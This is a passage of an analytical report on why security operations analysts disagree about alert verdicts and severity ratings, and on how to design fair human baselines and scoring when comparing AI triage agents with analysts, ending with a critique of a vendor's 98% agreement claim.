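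*It is Not Yet Another Tool*, based on 14 months of fieldwork in a university SOC, reports that analysts who closed the same type of alert reached the same conclusion in different ways. Some looked up every outside address first. Others identified the internal machine first and stopped looking up addresses once they found a harmless explanation, such as a routine software update. The order of these checks matters more when the first piece of evidence is misleading and the analyst stops there.

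Banstola and colleagues describe their AI agent reviewing an alert for a possible SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in a web request. The agent called it malicious because the detection rule had matched and VirusTotal, which combines results from many security scanners, also showed detections. A researcher working as an analyst then told the agent to check the traffic itself. The request was for an image with "Reverse(1)" in its file name, and the rule was meant to detect a database function called REVERSE. The agent changed its verdict to a likely false positive. Two people could disagree in the same way if one stopped at the scanner results and the other read the request.

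### Different thresholds for escalation

Analysts can also agree on how likely an attack is and still disagree about whether to escalate. Suppose two analysts each see a 10% chance that a suspicious login is an attack. One considers a missed attack 19 times as bad as a needless escalation, so she should escalate any alert with more than a 5% chance of being an attack. The other considers it four times as bad, so his threshold is 20% and he closes the alert.

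An analyst's employer can affect these weights. An engineer at a company that monitors outside customers told Alahmadi and colleagues that most analysts were afraid not to report an alert, so they sent customers a great many. The researchers link this to the fear of looking incompetent or being fined. Other SOCs judge analysts by how many alerts they close, which encourages them to report fewer.

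Teams within one company can differ too. Before the American retailer Target lost customers' card data in 2013, its SOC in Bangalore escalated an alert about the attackers' malware to its SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest the security team may have been skeptical of the new detection tool, but why it did not act is uncertain.

The interview evidence on thresholds rests on remarks by only a few people. It also can't explain why one analyst at the Indonesian SOC described earlier escalated more than 3.5 times as many alerts as a colleague, since both had the same employer. Personal caution may matter as much as the type of SOC.

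### Different meanings of "false positive"

Analysts who agree about the facts may still choose different labels, as the scanner example showed. The engineer quoted above said that customers call an alert a false positive if they already know about the activity. By that definition, a phone call to the customer could change the verdict without revealing anything new about the event.

The term "benign trigger" settles how to classify some of these cases. For example, it fits well the flood of alerts that one interviewee's SOC received about outdated versions of Java, which many customers still ran. The interviewee called the rules noisy but said they always did what they should.

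Another of this interviewee's examples is harder to classify. A customer sold a product called a "drop table", and every sale set off an SQL injection alert because the same words form a command that deletes a database table. One analyst could call the alert a benign trigger because the rule matched the text it was written to detect, while another could call it a false alarm because the request contained no database command.

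These differences make practitioners' estimates of false positives hard to interpret. The "99%" in the title of the paper by Alahmadi and colleagues is one analyst's estimate of the share of alerts that are false positives. The researchers conclude that most of these alerts were benign triggers, but the person who introduced that term worked at a different SOC and was also giving an impression rather than a count. In their survey, one respondent said that one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, while another said that 50 in 200 were legitimate. The respondents' SOCs may have faced different alerts, or the respondents may have counted different things.

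### What training and written procedures can fix

Disagreement that arises because analysts use different labels is the easiest to remove, because a SOC can merge the labels. The Eindhoven SOC uses "not worth escalating" for false alarms, harmless scans, minor policy violations and failed attacks. But the SOC can't tell from that verdict alone which detection rules need repair.

Procedures can also lead analysts to consult more similar evidence. With the tool, analysts checked an alert's relevance in every investigation, compared with about half without it. Kersten and colleagues did not assign analysts to the two groups at random, but the change is large and concerns information the tool prompted analysts to collect, which suggests that the tool contributed to it. The tool also reduced the number of steps analysts took on alerts worth escalating, but not on other alerts. Some extra checks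 added little. One analyst found that no connection had succeeded, kept investigating, and finally dismissed the alert while admitting that they did not understand the attack.

Written rules can reduce differences in threshold within a SOC, for instance by requiring escalation of every suspicious login to an administrator's account. But they can't make analysts estimate probabilities the same way when no rule applies. SOCs also shouldn't all use the same threshold, because customers want different things. SOCs that serve several customers often keep a separate playbook, or set of written steps, for each one. But a manager told Alahmadi and colleagues that some customers were undecided about whether they wanted to hear about certain alerts.

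Unwritten knowledge is the hardest cause of disagreement to remove. A SOC can write down its backup schedule and its scanners, but these records soon go out of date. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 15 of 20 respondents agreed that keeping up with changes to the network was difficult but necessary for understanding alerts. Analysts also have to find the right record in time. In the test by Moosmann and colleagues, participants had access to the asset database. The strongest compared it with several fields in the logs, while one of the weakest wrote only that the action had been blocked and was therefore fine. Moosmann and colleagues recommend adding details about the machine and known business processes directly to the alert, which would help more than another document to search.

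### What practitioners expect of AI verdicts

Practitioners may want AI to use a different threshold for escalating alerts than analysts do. A majority of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed said that language models should lean toward false positives, and some wanted people to make the final check. An agent built this way would escalate doubtful alerts that analysts close, so it would agree with analysts less often even though it was doing what its users had asked for.

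This preference also means more false positives to check, and participants named time pressure and fatigue among the reasons people accept a model's answer without checking it. A few admitted that they didn't always check. Many wanted the model to give reasons and sources for its verdicts, but one engineer warned that it could give convincing reasons for a wrong answer.

Most participants preferred assistance to full automation, but they disagreed about the risks. One analyst accepted automatic account locking because an administrator could unlock a wrongly locked account the next day, while another considered automated actions too risky. About half attributed unreliable answers to missing context, such as information about the customer's systems. The participants were security specialists and may have misjudged the cause. The interviews began in January 2025, so some opinions about what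 models can do are probably out of date. Better models would still need this context, such as information about the nightly backups, or a way to look it up.

### Does discussion resolve disagreement?

Most experiments have analysts work alone, so they can't settle doubtful cases by asking someone else. Moosmann and colleagues say that individual work is common in SOCs. But a security chief with an in-house SOC told Alahmadi and colleagues that an analyst there could turn around and ask the manager, who sat three feet away.

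Asking someone who knows the missing fact can settle the matter quickly. SOCs that monitor outside customers can ask them directly, for example, whether someone has changed a server that has gone quiet. Customers sometimes discover the change only because the SOC asked. But asking the nearest colleague is not always enough, as the team with the unexplained ICMP traffic found.

A laboratory experiment suggests that open discussion can also fail to bring out what only one person knows. In *Information pooling bias in collaborative security incident correlation* (2018), 30 teams of three tried to find links between security incidents. The researchers gave some incidents to most members of a team and others to only one. Teams were three times as likely to discuss the incidents most members had, and without special aids they were poor at linking the others. Visual displays designed to support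 recognition and memory reduced the bias. Linking incidents is a different task from judging a single alert, so this is only indirect evidence about verdicts. But the same bias could keep an analyst who knows about a company purchase or a new scanner from mentioning it.

Discussion can also produce agreement without improving accuracy. A junior analyst may adopt a manager's verdict because of the manager's position, and if the manager is wrong, both will be wrong. As with AI advice, a tester could record each analyst's verdict before and after the discussion, then compare both verdicts with independent evidence of what happened. None of these studies did this, so they can't show how often discussion changes a verdict or how often the change is an improvement.

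## Disagreement about severity

After deciding that an attack is real, an analyst has to judge how serious it is, because a SOC can't respond to everything at once. A severity rating, such as low, medium, high or critical, combines the likelihood of further harm, the damage the attacker has done or could do, and the value of the affected system.

Suppose an attacker logs in to a claims handler's account at the insurance company with a stolen password. Two analysts agree that the alert is a true positive, that the attacker opened no files, and that the company reset the password within ten minutes. One rates the alert medium because the attacker did no damage. The other rates it critical because the account gives access to 40,000 customers' medical records, and the attacker may have left another way in. They agree on the facts but weigh actual and possible damage differently.

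Knowing the organization matters for severity as well as for verdicts. A SOC practitioner in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) said that a machine's role can completely change an alert's priority. An analyst who doesn't know what a claims handler's account can open may reach the right verdict but assign the wrong severity.

### Weighted kappa on a four-level scale

Confusing "high" with "critical" may delay a response by an hour, while confusing "low" with "critical" may mean that nobody responds. Weighted kappa, the version for ordered scales, reflects this difference:

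weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty / average penalty expected by chance)

Suppose two pairs of analysts each rate 100 alerts, and every analyst uses each of the four severity levels 25 times. Each pair agrees on 80 alerts. The first pair's 20 disagreements are all between high and critical, while the second pair's are all between low and critical.

With linear weights, the penalty is the number of levels between the two ratings. The first pair disagreed by one level on 20 of 100 alerts, so its average penalty is 0.20. If the analysts assigned ratings at random, the average would be 1.25, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.20/1.25, or 0.84. The second pair's disagreements each span three levels, so its average penalty is 0.60 and its weighted kappa is 0.52. Quadratic weights square the number of levels, so a low–critical disagreement gets nine times the penalty of a high–critical one.

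| Disagreements | Exact agreement | Ordinary kappa | Linear weights | Quadratic weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High and critical | 80% | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Low and critical | 80% | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.28 |

The choice of weights also affects kappa with real ratings. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of security controls on a scale from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 60% of 30 cases and scores within one level of each other in 96.7%. Kappa was 0.58 with linear weights and 0.73 with quadratic weights.

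### How consistently people rate software flaws

The most detailed studies of severity ratings concern software flaws, not SOC alerts. They use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry standard. In version 3.1, a rater chooses values for eight elements, and a formula turns them into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and 9.0 or more are critical.

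In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 active CVSS users who had used it for 6.5 years on average. Each rated four security problems from a set of eight. The study focused on three elements that experienced raters had described as troublesome. The last column below is calculated from the approximate shares reported in the paper.

| Element | Flaw | Most common answer | Share choosing it | Chance that two raters agree |
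|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Google Chrome | Network | 70% | 58% |
| Attack vector | Adobe Acrobat | Local | 60% | 52% |
| User interaction | Reflected cross-site scripting | Required | 76% | 64% |
| User interaction | Stored cross-site scripting | Required | 58% | 51% |
| Scope | Each of five flaws | Unchanged | 60% | 52% |

The attack vector is the route an attacker uses. In the Acrobat case, a malicious document may arrive by email but does its damage when someone opens it on a computer, so raters could argue for either "network" or "local". Raters also disagreed about user interaction. A reflected cross-site scripting attack requires the victim to click a prepared link, while a stored one runs malicious code for anyone who visits the page. In the official examples, the visit counts as interaction, but many raters didn't count it. Scope concerns whether an attack can reach beyond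 the vulnerable component. One participant said of it, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses."

Such differences can change the severity level. The official examples give the Acrobat flaw a score of 7.8, which is high. A rater who chose "network" and "changed scope" but agreed on the other six elements would get 9.6, which is critical.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same problems again, mixed with two new ones. The severity changed in 43% of the repeat ratings (51 of 118), and 68% of the participants changed at least one. If the changes had been spread randomly among participants, about 68% would have changed at least one, so the result doesn't suggest that a few unusually careless raters were responsible. The new ratings were higher in 27 cases and lower in 24, which looks more like random variation than a general shift towards higher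 or lower severity.

These figures probably overstate disagreement in ordinary work. Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose difficult elements, and participants worked alone from short descriptions, whereas 55% said colleagues always or often reviewed their scores at work. Two of the eight problems were missing protections rather than flaws an attacker could exploit directly, and raters disagreed about whether CVSS should apply to them at all. One participant wanted a low score for such a problem and picked an unsuitable attack vector to get it.

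Years of experience with CVSS did not predict accuracy. Participants who used the official documentation while rating were more accurate, but 30% of participants had never read it. Together, the measured personal factors explained only about 12% of the variation in accuracy.

### Students and professionals

An earlier experiment also found that experience had a limited effect. In *Measuring the accuracy of software vulnerability assessments*, Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues (2020) asked 35 computer science students without security training, 19 security students and 19 security professionals with a median of six years' experience to rate 30 flaws in 90 minutes. The reference ratings came from the expert group that maintains CVSS. The researchers left out the scope metric because even those experts had trouble with it.

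Security professionals and security students both made fewer errors than computer science students. The professionals were no more accurate than the security students on six of the seven elements, but on user interaction their odds of a mistake were less than half the security students'. On some elements, 30% to 60% of a group's answers were wrong, though most of these errors were only one step from the reference answer.

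None of the participants had rated flaws with this version of CVSS before, and they had only three minutes and a short description for each flaw. The experiment was therefore not a fair test of what professionals can do in their own jobs.

Severity levels can also hide errors. For a flaw in a Windows fax program, Allodi and colleagues print one randomly chosen answer from each group. The computer science student got all seven elements wrong and was confident in the answer. The security student and the professional each got one wrong. With scope unchanged, these answers give CVSS scores of 5.0, 7.3 and 8.4, compared with 7.8 for the experts. The computer science student's score is therefore medium, only one level below the experts' rating of high, and the other two scores are also high despite the mistakes.

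Expert organizations also disagree about severity. *An Investigation into Inconsistency of Software Vulnerability Severity across Data Sources* (2021) compared ratings by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, with those in the US National Vulnerability Database. Mozilla gave 1,092 of 2,455 flaws (44%) a higher severity than the database did.

### What plausibly carries over to alerts

Rating a flaw means judging what an attacker could do to any organization that uses the software, while rating an alert means judging what someone has done, or may be doing, to one organization. Disputes about the definition of "scope" therefore have no direct equivalent in a SOC that doesn't use CVSS.

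Disagreement about consequences is more likely to carry over to security operations. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which helps coordinate responses to software flaws, tested an alternative to CVSS that considers an organization's circumstances. In CERT/CC's *Evaluation of the Draft Trees*, six analysts rated nine flaws from the viewpoints of the software's supplier and an organization using it. They all received the same information and discussed their disagreements before the researchers calculated kappa.

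| Question | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Are attackers already exploiting the flaw? | 0.81 |
| How much control would an attacker gain? | 0.68 |
| How exposed is the system? | 0.48 |
| How would it affect the organization's mission? | 0.15 |
| How would it affect people's safety? | 0.12 |

Agreement was high on facts about the attack and low on its consequences. The comparison is imperfect because the last two questions had five possible answers and the others had fewer. Fleiss' kappa also ignores the order of the answers, and on these two questions the analysts were never more than two steps apart. But five of the six analysts had designed the system, so outsiders might have agreed even less. Analysts in an in-house SOC could agree more on consequences because they know their organization better than people rating an invented company do, though this advantage would be smaller at a SOC with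 many outside customers.

More knowledge can also make the task harder. *Estimating the Assessment Difficulty of CVSS Environmental Metrics* describes an experiment in which 29 students adjusted CVSS ratings to fit a particular network. They found the guidelines significantly harder to apply when the network was segmented than when it was flat. An analyst rating an alert faces a similar problem because the possible damage depends on which other systems the attacker can reach.

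Two other findings about CVSS raters probably apply to SOC analysts in some form: raters may change their own ratings when they see a case again, and most disagreements between raters are one level wide. The rates from these studies, including the 43%, should not serve as estimates for alerts.

### Direct evidence on alerts and incidents

No published study seems to measure how often working analysts give the same SOC alert the same severity. Suitable data are scarce, and Ndichu and colleagues found no public dataset that fully supports testing alert prioritization with analysts' real decisions, investigation records and long-term context.

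*Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (2026) partly fills this gap by adding expert rankings to Microsoft's GUIDE dataset of one million incidents. Experts ranked the incidents in each organization's queue by how soon an analyst should look at them. Ranking avoids disagreement that comes only from different thresholds, but it doesn't show whether the first incident in a queue is an emergency or just more urgent than the others.

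The closest comparison between verdicts and severity ratings comes from social media. *Analyzing the Perceived Severity of Cybersecurity Threats Reported on Social Media* (2019) compared experts' judgments of tweets about security threats with the majority answers of paid online workers. Kappa was 0.66 on whether a threat existed and 0.52 on its severity, even though ten workers voted on severity and only five on existence. The workers were not analysts, but the result fits the expectation that severity is harder to agree on.

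Detailed instructions may help analysts agree on severity. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people rated threats to a payment system for AI agents. They answered 21 questions about each threat, and the researchers calculated the severity level from their answers. Pairs of raters reached the same level 92% of the time. However, the raters had practiced on two examples, and the researchers had specified the system's design for each threat, which removed some of the uncertainty an analyst would face. The study also covered only 25 threats, so its estimate of agreement corrected for chance is imprecise (weighted alpha 0.80, 95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.98).

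Governments have official scales for incidents, but these mainly measure harm to a country. According to the *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, it uses eight factors, including the effect on services, the effect on information and how easily the victim can recover. The Cyber Policy Portal, a database of national policies, says a weighted average of the answers for these factors gives a score from 0 to 100, which determines a priority from "baseline" to "emergency". US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo* encourages organizations to adapt the options and values to their own needs, so two organizations could give identical answers about an incident and get different scores.

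Britain sorts cyber incidents into six categories of severity. ITPro's *The UK will face a category one attack in the future* describes the most serious as sustained disruption of essential services or harm to national security, with severe economic or social consequences or loss of life. Only the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and law enforcement may assign a category, according to the NCSC's *Categorising UK cyber incidents*. A victim therefore can't publish a competing official rating, but two officials might still choose different categories for the same incident.

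New Zealand's NCSC also uses six categories, and put a 2020 attack on the stock exchange and a 2021 ransomware attack on a district health board in the second most serious. Level 1 is the worst on both of these scales, but IT Brew's *UK’s CMC to rank cyber incident severity* (2025) explains that it is the mildest on the five-point scale of Britain's independent Cyber Monitoring Centre. An attack that closed the insurance company for a week might rank low on any national scale, but the company's own SOC would rate it critical.

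### Scoring an agent's severity ratings

The agent that scores best can depend on which measure the tester chooses. Suppose three agents rate 100 alerts on the four-level scale, and the reference ratings are correct. The SOC considers each level that a rating is too low five times as bad as each level that it is too high.

| Agent | Mistakes | Exactly right | Average distance | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
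| A | 10 critical alerts rated low | 90% | 0.30 | 150 |
| B | 20 alerts rated one level too low | 80% | 0.20 | 100 |
| C | 25 alerts rated one level too high | 75% | 0.25 | 25 |

Agent A scores best on exact matches, B on distance, and C when errors in one direction carry a larger penalty than errors in the other. Weighted kappa would not show C's advantage because it penalizes errors in both directions equally.

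The same conflict occurs in real systems. *Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared statistical classifiers that sorted 82,332 network records into four severity levels. The reference levels came from the type of attack, not from analysts. LightGBM and CatBoost are standard methods. ARAT, the researchers' own system, chooses the higher rating when its two classifiers disagree. The last column is calculated from the other two.

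| System | Exactly right | Rated too low | Rated too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 80.6% | 4.6% | 14.8% |
| CatBoost | 79.5% | 2.1% | 18.4% |
| ARAT | 73.6% | 1.7% | 24.7% |

If all mistakes in the same direction are equally bad, LightGBM is the best of the three when under-rating is less than about 1.4 times as bad as over-rating. CatBoost is best between about 1.4 and 15 times, and ARAT is best above that. ARAT's low rate of under-rating depends on analysts correctly resolving the 6.8% of records it sends them for review.

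A tester should therefore decide how much each kind of error counts before seeing the results, and score analysts with the same measure. Having the same analysts repeat their ratings would also help. In the CVSS follow-up, people gave a flaw the same severity as they had before only 57% of the time, so an agent that matched a single rating of those flaws 60% of the time would have agreed with it about as often as the person who gave it.

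## Recruiting baseline analysts and setting their time limits

A tester who measures a human baseline has to decide who takes part, what they may use and how long they get. Each choice can raise or lower the human score, which changes how good the same agent looks by comparison. The table gives the conditions in five studies where analysts judged either alerts or reported emails without seeing an AI's verdict.

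| Study | Participants | Items per person | Time per item | Tools | Source of reference verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghifiardi and Rachman | 4 analysts from one SOC | Two sets of 149 to 3,027 alerts | 1 to 18 seconds | Review sheet | The SOC's earlier verdicts |
| Microsoft's phishing trial (control group) | 52 outside analysts | 25 emails | 57 seconds | Read-only folder of evidence | Expert graders and security researchers |
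| Moosmann and colleagues | 12 analysts from one SOC | 6 cases | About 5 minutes | Their SOC's own tools | Incident records and asset database |
| Kersten and colleagues (2023) | 10 newly hired interns | 80 alerts, 20 of them scored | About 10 minutes (estimated) | Near copy of their SOC's system | One tier-two analyst |
| Later study at the same SOC | 4 tier-one analysts | 10 alerts | 10 minutes (median) | New investigation tool | One tier-two analyst |

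Across these studies, the analysts with the most time per item had more than 600 times as long as those with the least, yet a vendor could describe any of these groups as "human analysts".

### Who takes part

Job titles and experience don't reliably predict how a group will score. In Microsoft's trial, having less than a year's experience was associated with recall eight or nine percentage points higher, probably because junior analysts spend more of their time on reported emails. Recruiting only senior analysts to set a demanding baseline might therefore have produced one with lower recall.

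Screening out weaker participants raises the human baseline. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* reports that for six of the ten SuperGLUE language tests, only people who scored at or above the median in a training round could continue. The published "human" score therefore describes the better half of the applicants. Removing people afterward has a similar effect. Microsoft's researchers excluded 13 low scorers, including four in the control group who all scored below 40%. If the 52 analysts are those who remained, adding the four back would lower the group's average score by at least two percentage points. The researchers say that the exclusions did not change their overall findings. A tester who removes people for poor effort should set the rule in advance, along with a rule for runs in which the agent crashes or gives no verdict.

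Pay can affect effort. Tedeschi and colleagues found hourly rates from $3.60 to $23.75 across language benchmarks, and suspect that the lowest rate partly explains why systems beat people so clearly on one reading test. For ethical reasons, Moosmann and colleagues offered no reward for good results, and they acknowledge that they couldn't check whether everyone tried. Bonuses also cause a problem, because people concentrate on whatever earns them, which in Microsoft's trial included speed.

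### Context, tools and colleagues

In-house analysts know the organization and its tools, but they may also remember the alerts. Moosmann and colleagues therefore chose cases from some weeks earlier. Kersten and colleagues used alerts from a customer network that the SOC recorded only for technical testing, so the analysts knew its address ranges but had not investigated the alerts. Outside analysts won't remember the alerts, but they also can't recognize a regular supplier or a routine backup. If the agent can search the asset database and past verdicts, the analysts need the same access.

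Analysts can struggle with a test's interface even if their SOC uses it every day, as one of the three weakest participants did in the exercise by Moosmann and colleagues.

The rules on seeking help also affect what a baseline measures. Moosmann and colleagues prohibited AI tools, which matched normal work because the SOC had none at the time. In a SOC where analysts use AI every day, the same rule would produce a baseline that doesn't reflect how they work. Comparing an agent with that baseline would show whether it is as good as an unaided analyst, but not whether it improves on what the SOC already does.

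The answers participants can choose from also affect the score. Participants in Microsoft's trial had to call each email malicious or not and couldn't return to an earlier one, so they had to guess when they were unsure. Ghifiardi and Rachman allowed "needs more info" as an answer. A tester who gives analysts that option should also give it to the agent, and should decide how to score it before the test.

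### Speed and accuracy

With more time, an analyst can check more sources, which should improve accuracy until further evidence stops changing the verdict. The best way to measure this would be to give similar analysts different time limits on the same alerts, but none of the five studies did so.

The closest comparison comes from the study by Ghifiardi and Rachman, in which one analyst had about 18 seconds per alert on one set and 1.4 seconds on another. The analyst's recall was 27% on the first set and 25% on the second. The extra time seems to have made little difference, but the sets contained different alerts, and even 18 seconds is rarely enough to search the logs.

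A longer time limit also helps only the analysts who use the extra time. Most participants told Moosmann and colleagues that 30 minutes was too short for six cases, but one finished in 18 minutes without looking at the alerts' detailed fields and was among the three weakest.

A fixed limit for every alert is likely to reduce recall most, because real attacks take longer to investigate. In the later Eindhoven study, investigations of alerts worth escalating took a median of 16.5 minutes, so a ten-minute limit would have cut short at least half of them. *SherAgent* (2026) reports that analysts need 10 to 20 minutes to triage and investigate one high-severity alert. A five-minute test is therefore better suited to triage than to investigation. Setting one limit for the whole set of alerts, as Moosmann and colleagues did, at least lets analysts spend less time on easy alerts and more on hard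 ones.

However, more time per alert isn't always better for the SOC. Suppose that 240 alerts arrive during an eight-hour shift and 12 of them are malicious. An analyst who spends two minutes on each alert gets through them all and, with a recall of 70%, catches about eight attacks. An analyst who spends ten minutes on each has a recall of 95% but reaches only 48 alerts, which include two or three attacks if they are a random selection. The slower analyst would score higher in a test but would miss most of the attacks that day.

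### Three fair comparisons

Giving the agent and the analyst equal time shows which of them reaches better verdicts when an answer is urgent, for example when ransomware is spreading. A short limit favors the agent, which can run many searches at once, so the result doesn't reliably show which would do better on alerts that can wait an hour.

Comparing analysts and agents at equal cost shows which gives more correct verdicts for the same money. If an analyst costs $60 an hour and takes ten minutes to reach a verdict, that verdict costs $10. For the same $10, an agent that costs $1 per run could run ten times or do one much longer investigation. The agent's cost should include paying people to check its work.

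The analyst's cost is harder to establish than this example suggests. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), which models the costs and benefits of language models in SOCs, found no standard way to measure analysts' effort per alert. Most industry figures give elapsed time instead. If an alert waits 50 minutes and then needs ten minutes of work, using elapsed time would raise its apparent cost from $10 to $60. The paper assumes, based on practitioners' experience, that triage takes 20% of the effort, analysis 50% and documentation 30%. If that is about right, a test that records only verdicts omits documentation, which is almost a third of an analyst's normal work and some of which an agent might also do.

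A third approach is to let the analyst and the agent each work under normal conditions. The analyst uses the usual tools, asks colleagues and escalates doubtful alerts, while the agent runs with its standard settings and the access the SOC would give it in practice. This shows what the SOC would gain or lose by replacing one with the other, which is usually what a buyer wants to know. But if the agent does better, the tester can't tell whether it reasoned better, had better data or spent longer on each alert.

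### Several runs against one attempt

An agent built on a language model can give different verdicts on the same alert in different runs. A tester could run it five times and count the alert as correctly classified if any verdict is right. With only two possible verdicts, the resulting score is almost meaningless, because five random guesses would include the right one 97% of the time. An agent that is right 70% of the time would score 99.8% if its mistakes were independent. A SOC couldn't achieve that accuracy, because it wouldn't know which of the five verdicts to believe.

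It could use the majority verdict, which would be right 84% of the time under the same assumptions. It could also escalate an alert whenever any run recommends it, though this would raise more false alarms. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested five ways of organizing an agent's investigation on the same 225 attack alerts and 1,022 harmless ones. Escalating whenever any of the five approaches did so would have caught 199 of the attacks (88%) but produced 143 false alarms. No single approach caught more than about 138 attacks (61%), judging by the best result on each type of attack, and only 32 attacks were caught by all five. Repeated runs of one agent would probably differ less than these five approaches did.

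Another practice is to run an agent through the whole test several times and publish its highest score. If the agent has a true accuracy of 80% on 100 equally difficult alerts, the best of five runs will average about 85%. An analyst who took the test once had no chance to discard a bad score. A fair comparison matches the agent's average over all runs with the analysts' average, and its majority verdict with that of a human panel.

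The best run does matter in some tests. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. They expect both the average and the maximum score to be informative, since a single dangerous answer could do great harm. A SOC needs an agent that is consistently right, so a high maximum matters much less.

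### Which human score to beat

Whether an agent matches human analysts can depend on which human score is used. Moosmann and colleagues tested twelve analysts on six cases. Their average score was 83%, and the median analyst got five cases right, also 83%. The best analysts got all six right, as did a majority vote of the group. An agent with five correct verdicts would therefore match the average and the median but fall short of the best analysts and the majority vote.

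Average accuracy is what a SOC can expect if whoever is free takes the next alert, so it is usually the right choice for a claim about replacing analysts' work. Median accuracy describes a typical analyst and is less sensitive to a few people who gave up. A panel's majority vote suits a claim that an agent is better than a team, but twelve analysts who each spend five minutes on an alert use an hour of working time.

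A short test can't identify the best analyst to use as the standard for a claim of "expert level". If all twelve analysts had the same 83% chance of being right on every case, about four would get all six cases right by luck, and four did. A tester should choose the best analyst on one set of alerts and then measure that person's accuracy on another.

### How many analysts and alerts

The same study shows why the number of decisions can be misleading. Twelve analysts and six cases give 72 decisions, of which 83% were correct. If every decision were independent, the 95% margin of error would be:

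1.96 × √(0.83 × 0.17 / 72) ≈ 0.09, or 9 percentage points

But a misleading case can cause many analysts to make the same mistake. Suppose that answers to the same case have a correlation of 0.2, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they are always the same. The 72 decisions then carry as much information as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = 72 / (1 + (12 − 1) × 0.2) ≈ 22

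The margin grows to about 15 points, so the analysts' accuracy on cases of this kind could plausibly be between 68% and 98%. An agent with a true accuracy of 95% would be clearly better than these analysts by the first calculation but not by the second.

The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption. The correlation in the published answers is close to zero, but six hand-picked cases are too few to estimate it reliably. Differences in skill between analysts could widen the margin further.

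Adding analysts soon stops helping if the number of cases stays the same. With six cases and a correlation of 0.2 between decisions on the same case, the effective number of independent decisions cannot exceed 30, however many analysts take part. Assigning two analysts to each of 36 cases would require the same 72 decisions but raise the effective number to 60, for a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

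In Ghifiardi and Rachman's study, two of the three models agreed on 149 alerts, of which one analyst had escalated 22. That was too few for a firm conclusion, so they recommend that at least three analysts review the set. But the 149 alerts came from only eight groups of alerts with identical features, so a wider range of alerts would probably help more than extra analysts.

Testing the agent and the analysts on the same alerts also makes the comparison more precise, because a difficult alert tends to lower both scores and the tester can analyze the difference alert by alert. Tedeschi and colleagues found that many language benchmarks didn't test people and systems on the same set of questions. On one test, people answered only 3% of the questions that the systems did.

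Preparation takes up much of the analysts' time in a small test. Moosmann and colleagues needed about three hours from each participant for a 30-minute exercise, including the introduction, questionnaires and logistics. That comes to about 36 hours for 72 decisions. Because much of this time doesn't depend on the number of cases, giving each analyst more cases would reduce the time per verdict, though fatigue could eventually affect accuracy.

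### What testers should report

Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) complained that benchmark papers often left out how many people provided the human score, who they were and what instructions they received. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) sets out 46 criteria for good practice and applies them to 24 AI benchmarks. The criteria include reporting both the human score and the score that random answers would get. Most of the benchmarks didn't report whether their results were statistically significant.

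STREAM has more detailed requirements for human baselines. McCaslin and colleagues, who consulted 23 experts, ask for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and any likely bias in the sample. Testers should also state how much time participants had, how much they used, what resources they could consult and what motivated them to do well. Human scores should come with a measure of uncertainty and an account of how the human test differed from the AI's. If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why and offer another point of comparison. All of this has to appear in the report itself, even if another paper already describes the baseline.

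Some of the security studies would not fully meet the standard. In 2023, for example, Kersten and colleagues estimated the time per alert instead of measuring it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three AI developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM and found that they included many of the recommended details inconsistently and left out a few altogether.

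STREAM covers only reporting, so a test can meet its requirements and still be badly designed. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it for chemical and biological tests, but they think extending it to cybersecurity would be fairly simple. A developer has good reason to correct a weak human baseline in a chemical or biological test, where it makes the model look more dangerous, but less reason to do so when announcing a security product, where it makes the agent look better.

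In a version for SOCs, testers should also report the base rate, the escalation rules given to analysts and agents, how blank or undecided answers were scored, and whether the analysts knew the organization.

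## Claims that AI agents match tier-one or tier-two analysts

The American security company CrowdStrike (2025) announced Charlotte AI Detection Triage, an AI product that triages alerts "with over 98% accuracy", and promised "expert-level SOC triage at machine speed". The product labels each alert a true or false positive, gives it a priority and recommends what to do next. "Expert-level" refers to CrowdStrike's Falcon Complete team, which monitors customers' systems and responds to attacks for them.

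CrowdStrike explains in a footnote that the 98% measures how often the product's triage decisions match the team's. A CrowdStrike blog post from the same day calls this an "agreement rate", which is more precise, but the company's data sheet, *Charlotte AI*, calls it "accuracy" and leaves the definition to a footnote. CrowdStrike's product page still did the same in September 2026. The product started with endpoint alerts, which come from individual computers and servers, and has since added identity and cloud alerts. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it has repeated the measurement.

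### What the 98% leaves open

CrowdStrike's announcement, blog posts, data sheet and product page don't give the number of alerts compared, the share that were malicious, or how often two Falcon Complete experts agree with each other. They also don't make clear whether a match requires the same verdict, priority and recommendation, or only the same verdict.

CrowdStrike says the product saves customers an average of more than 40 hours of work a week, calculated at five minutes per alert. That implies at least 480 alerts a week for the average customer. At 98% agreement, the product and the experts would differ on about ten of them.

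Suppose the experts consider 24 of the 480 alerts (5%) malicious. If the product dismissed ten of those 24 and made no other mistakes, its recall would be about 58%. If it instead escalated ten harmless alerts, its recall would be 100% and its precision about 71%. In both cases, it would agree with the experts on about 98% of the alerts. If fewer than 2% of the alerts were malicious, closing all of them without examining them would also produce 98% agreement.

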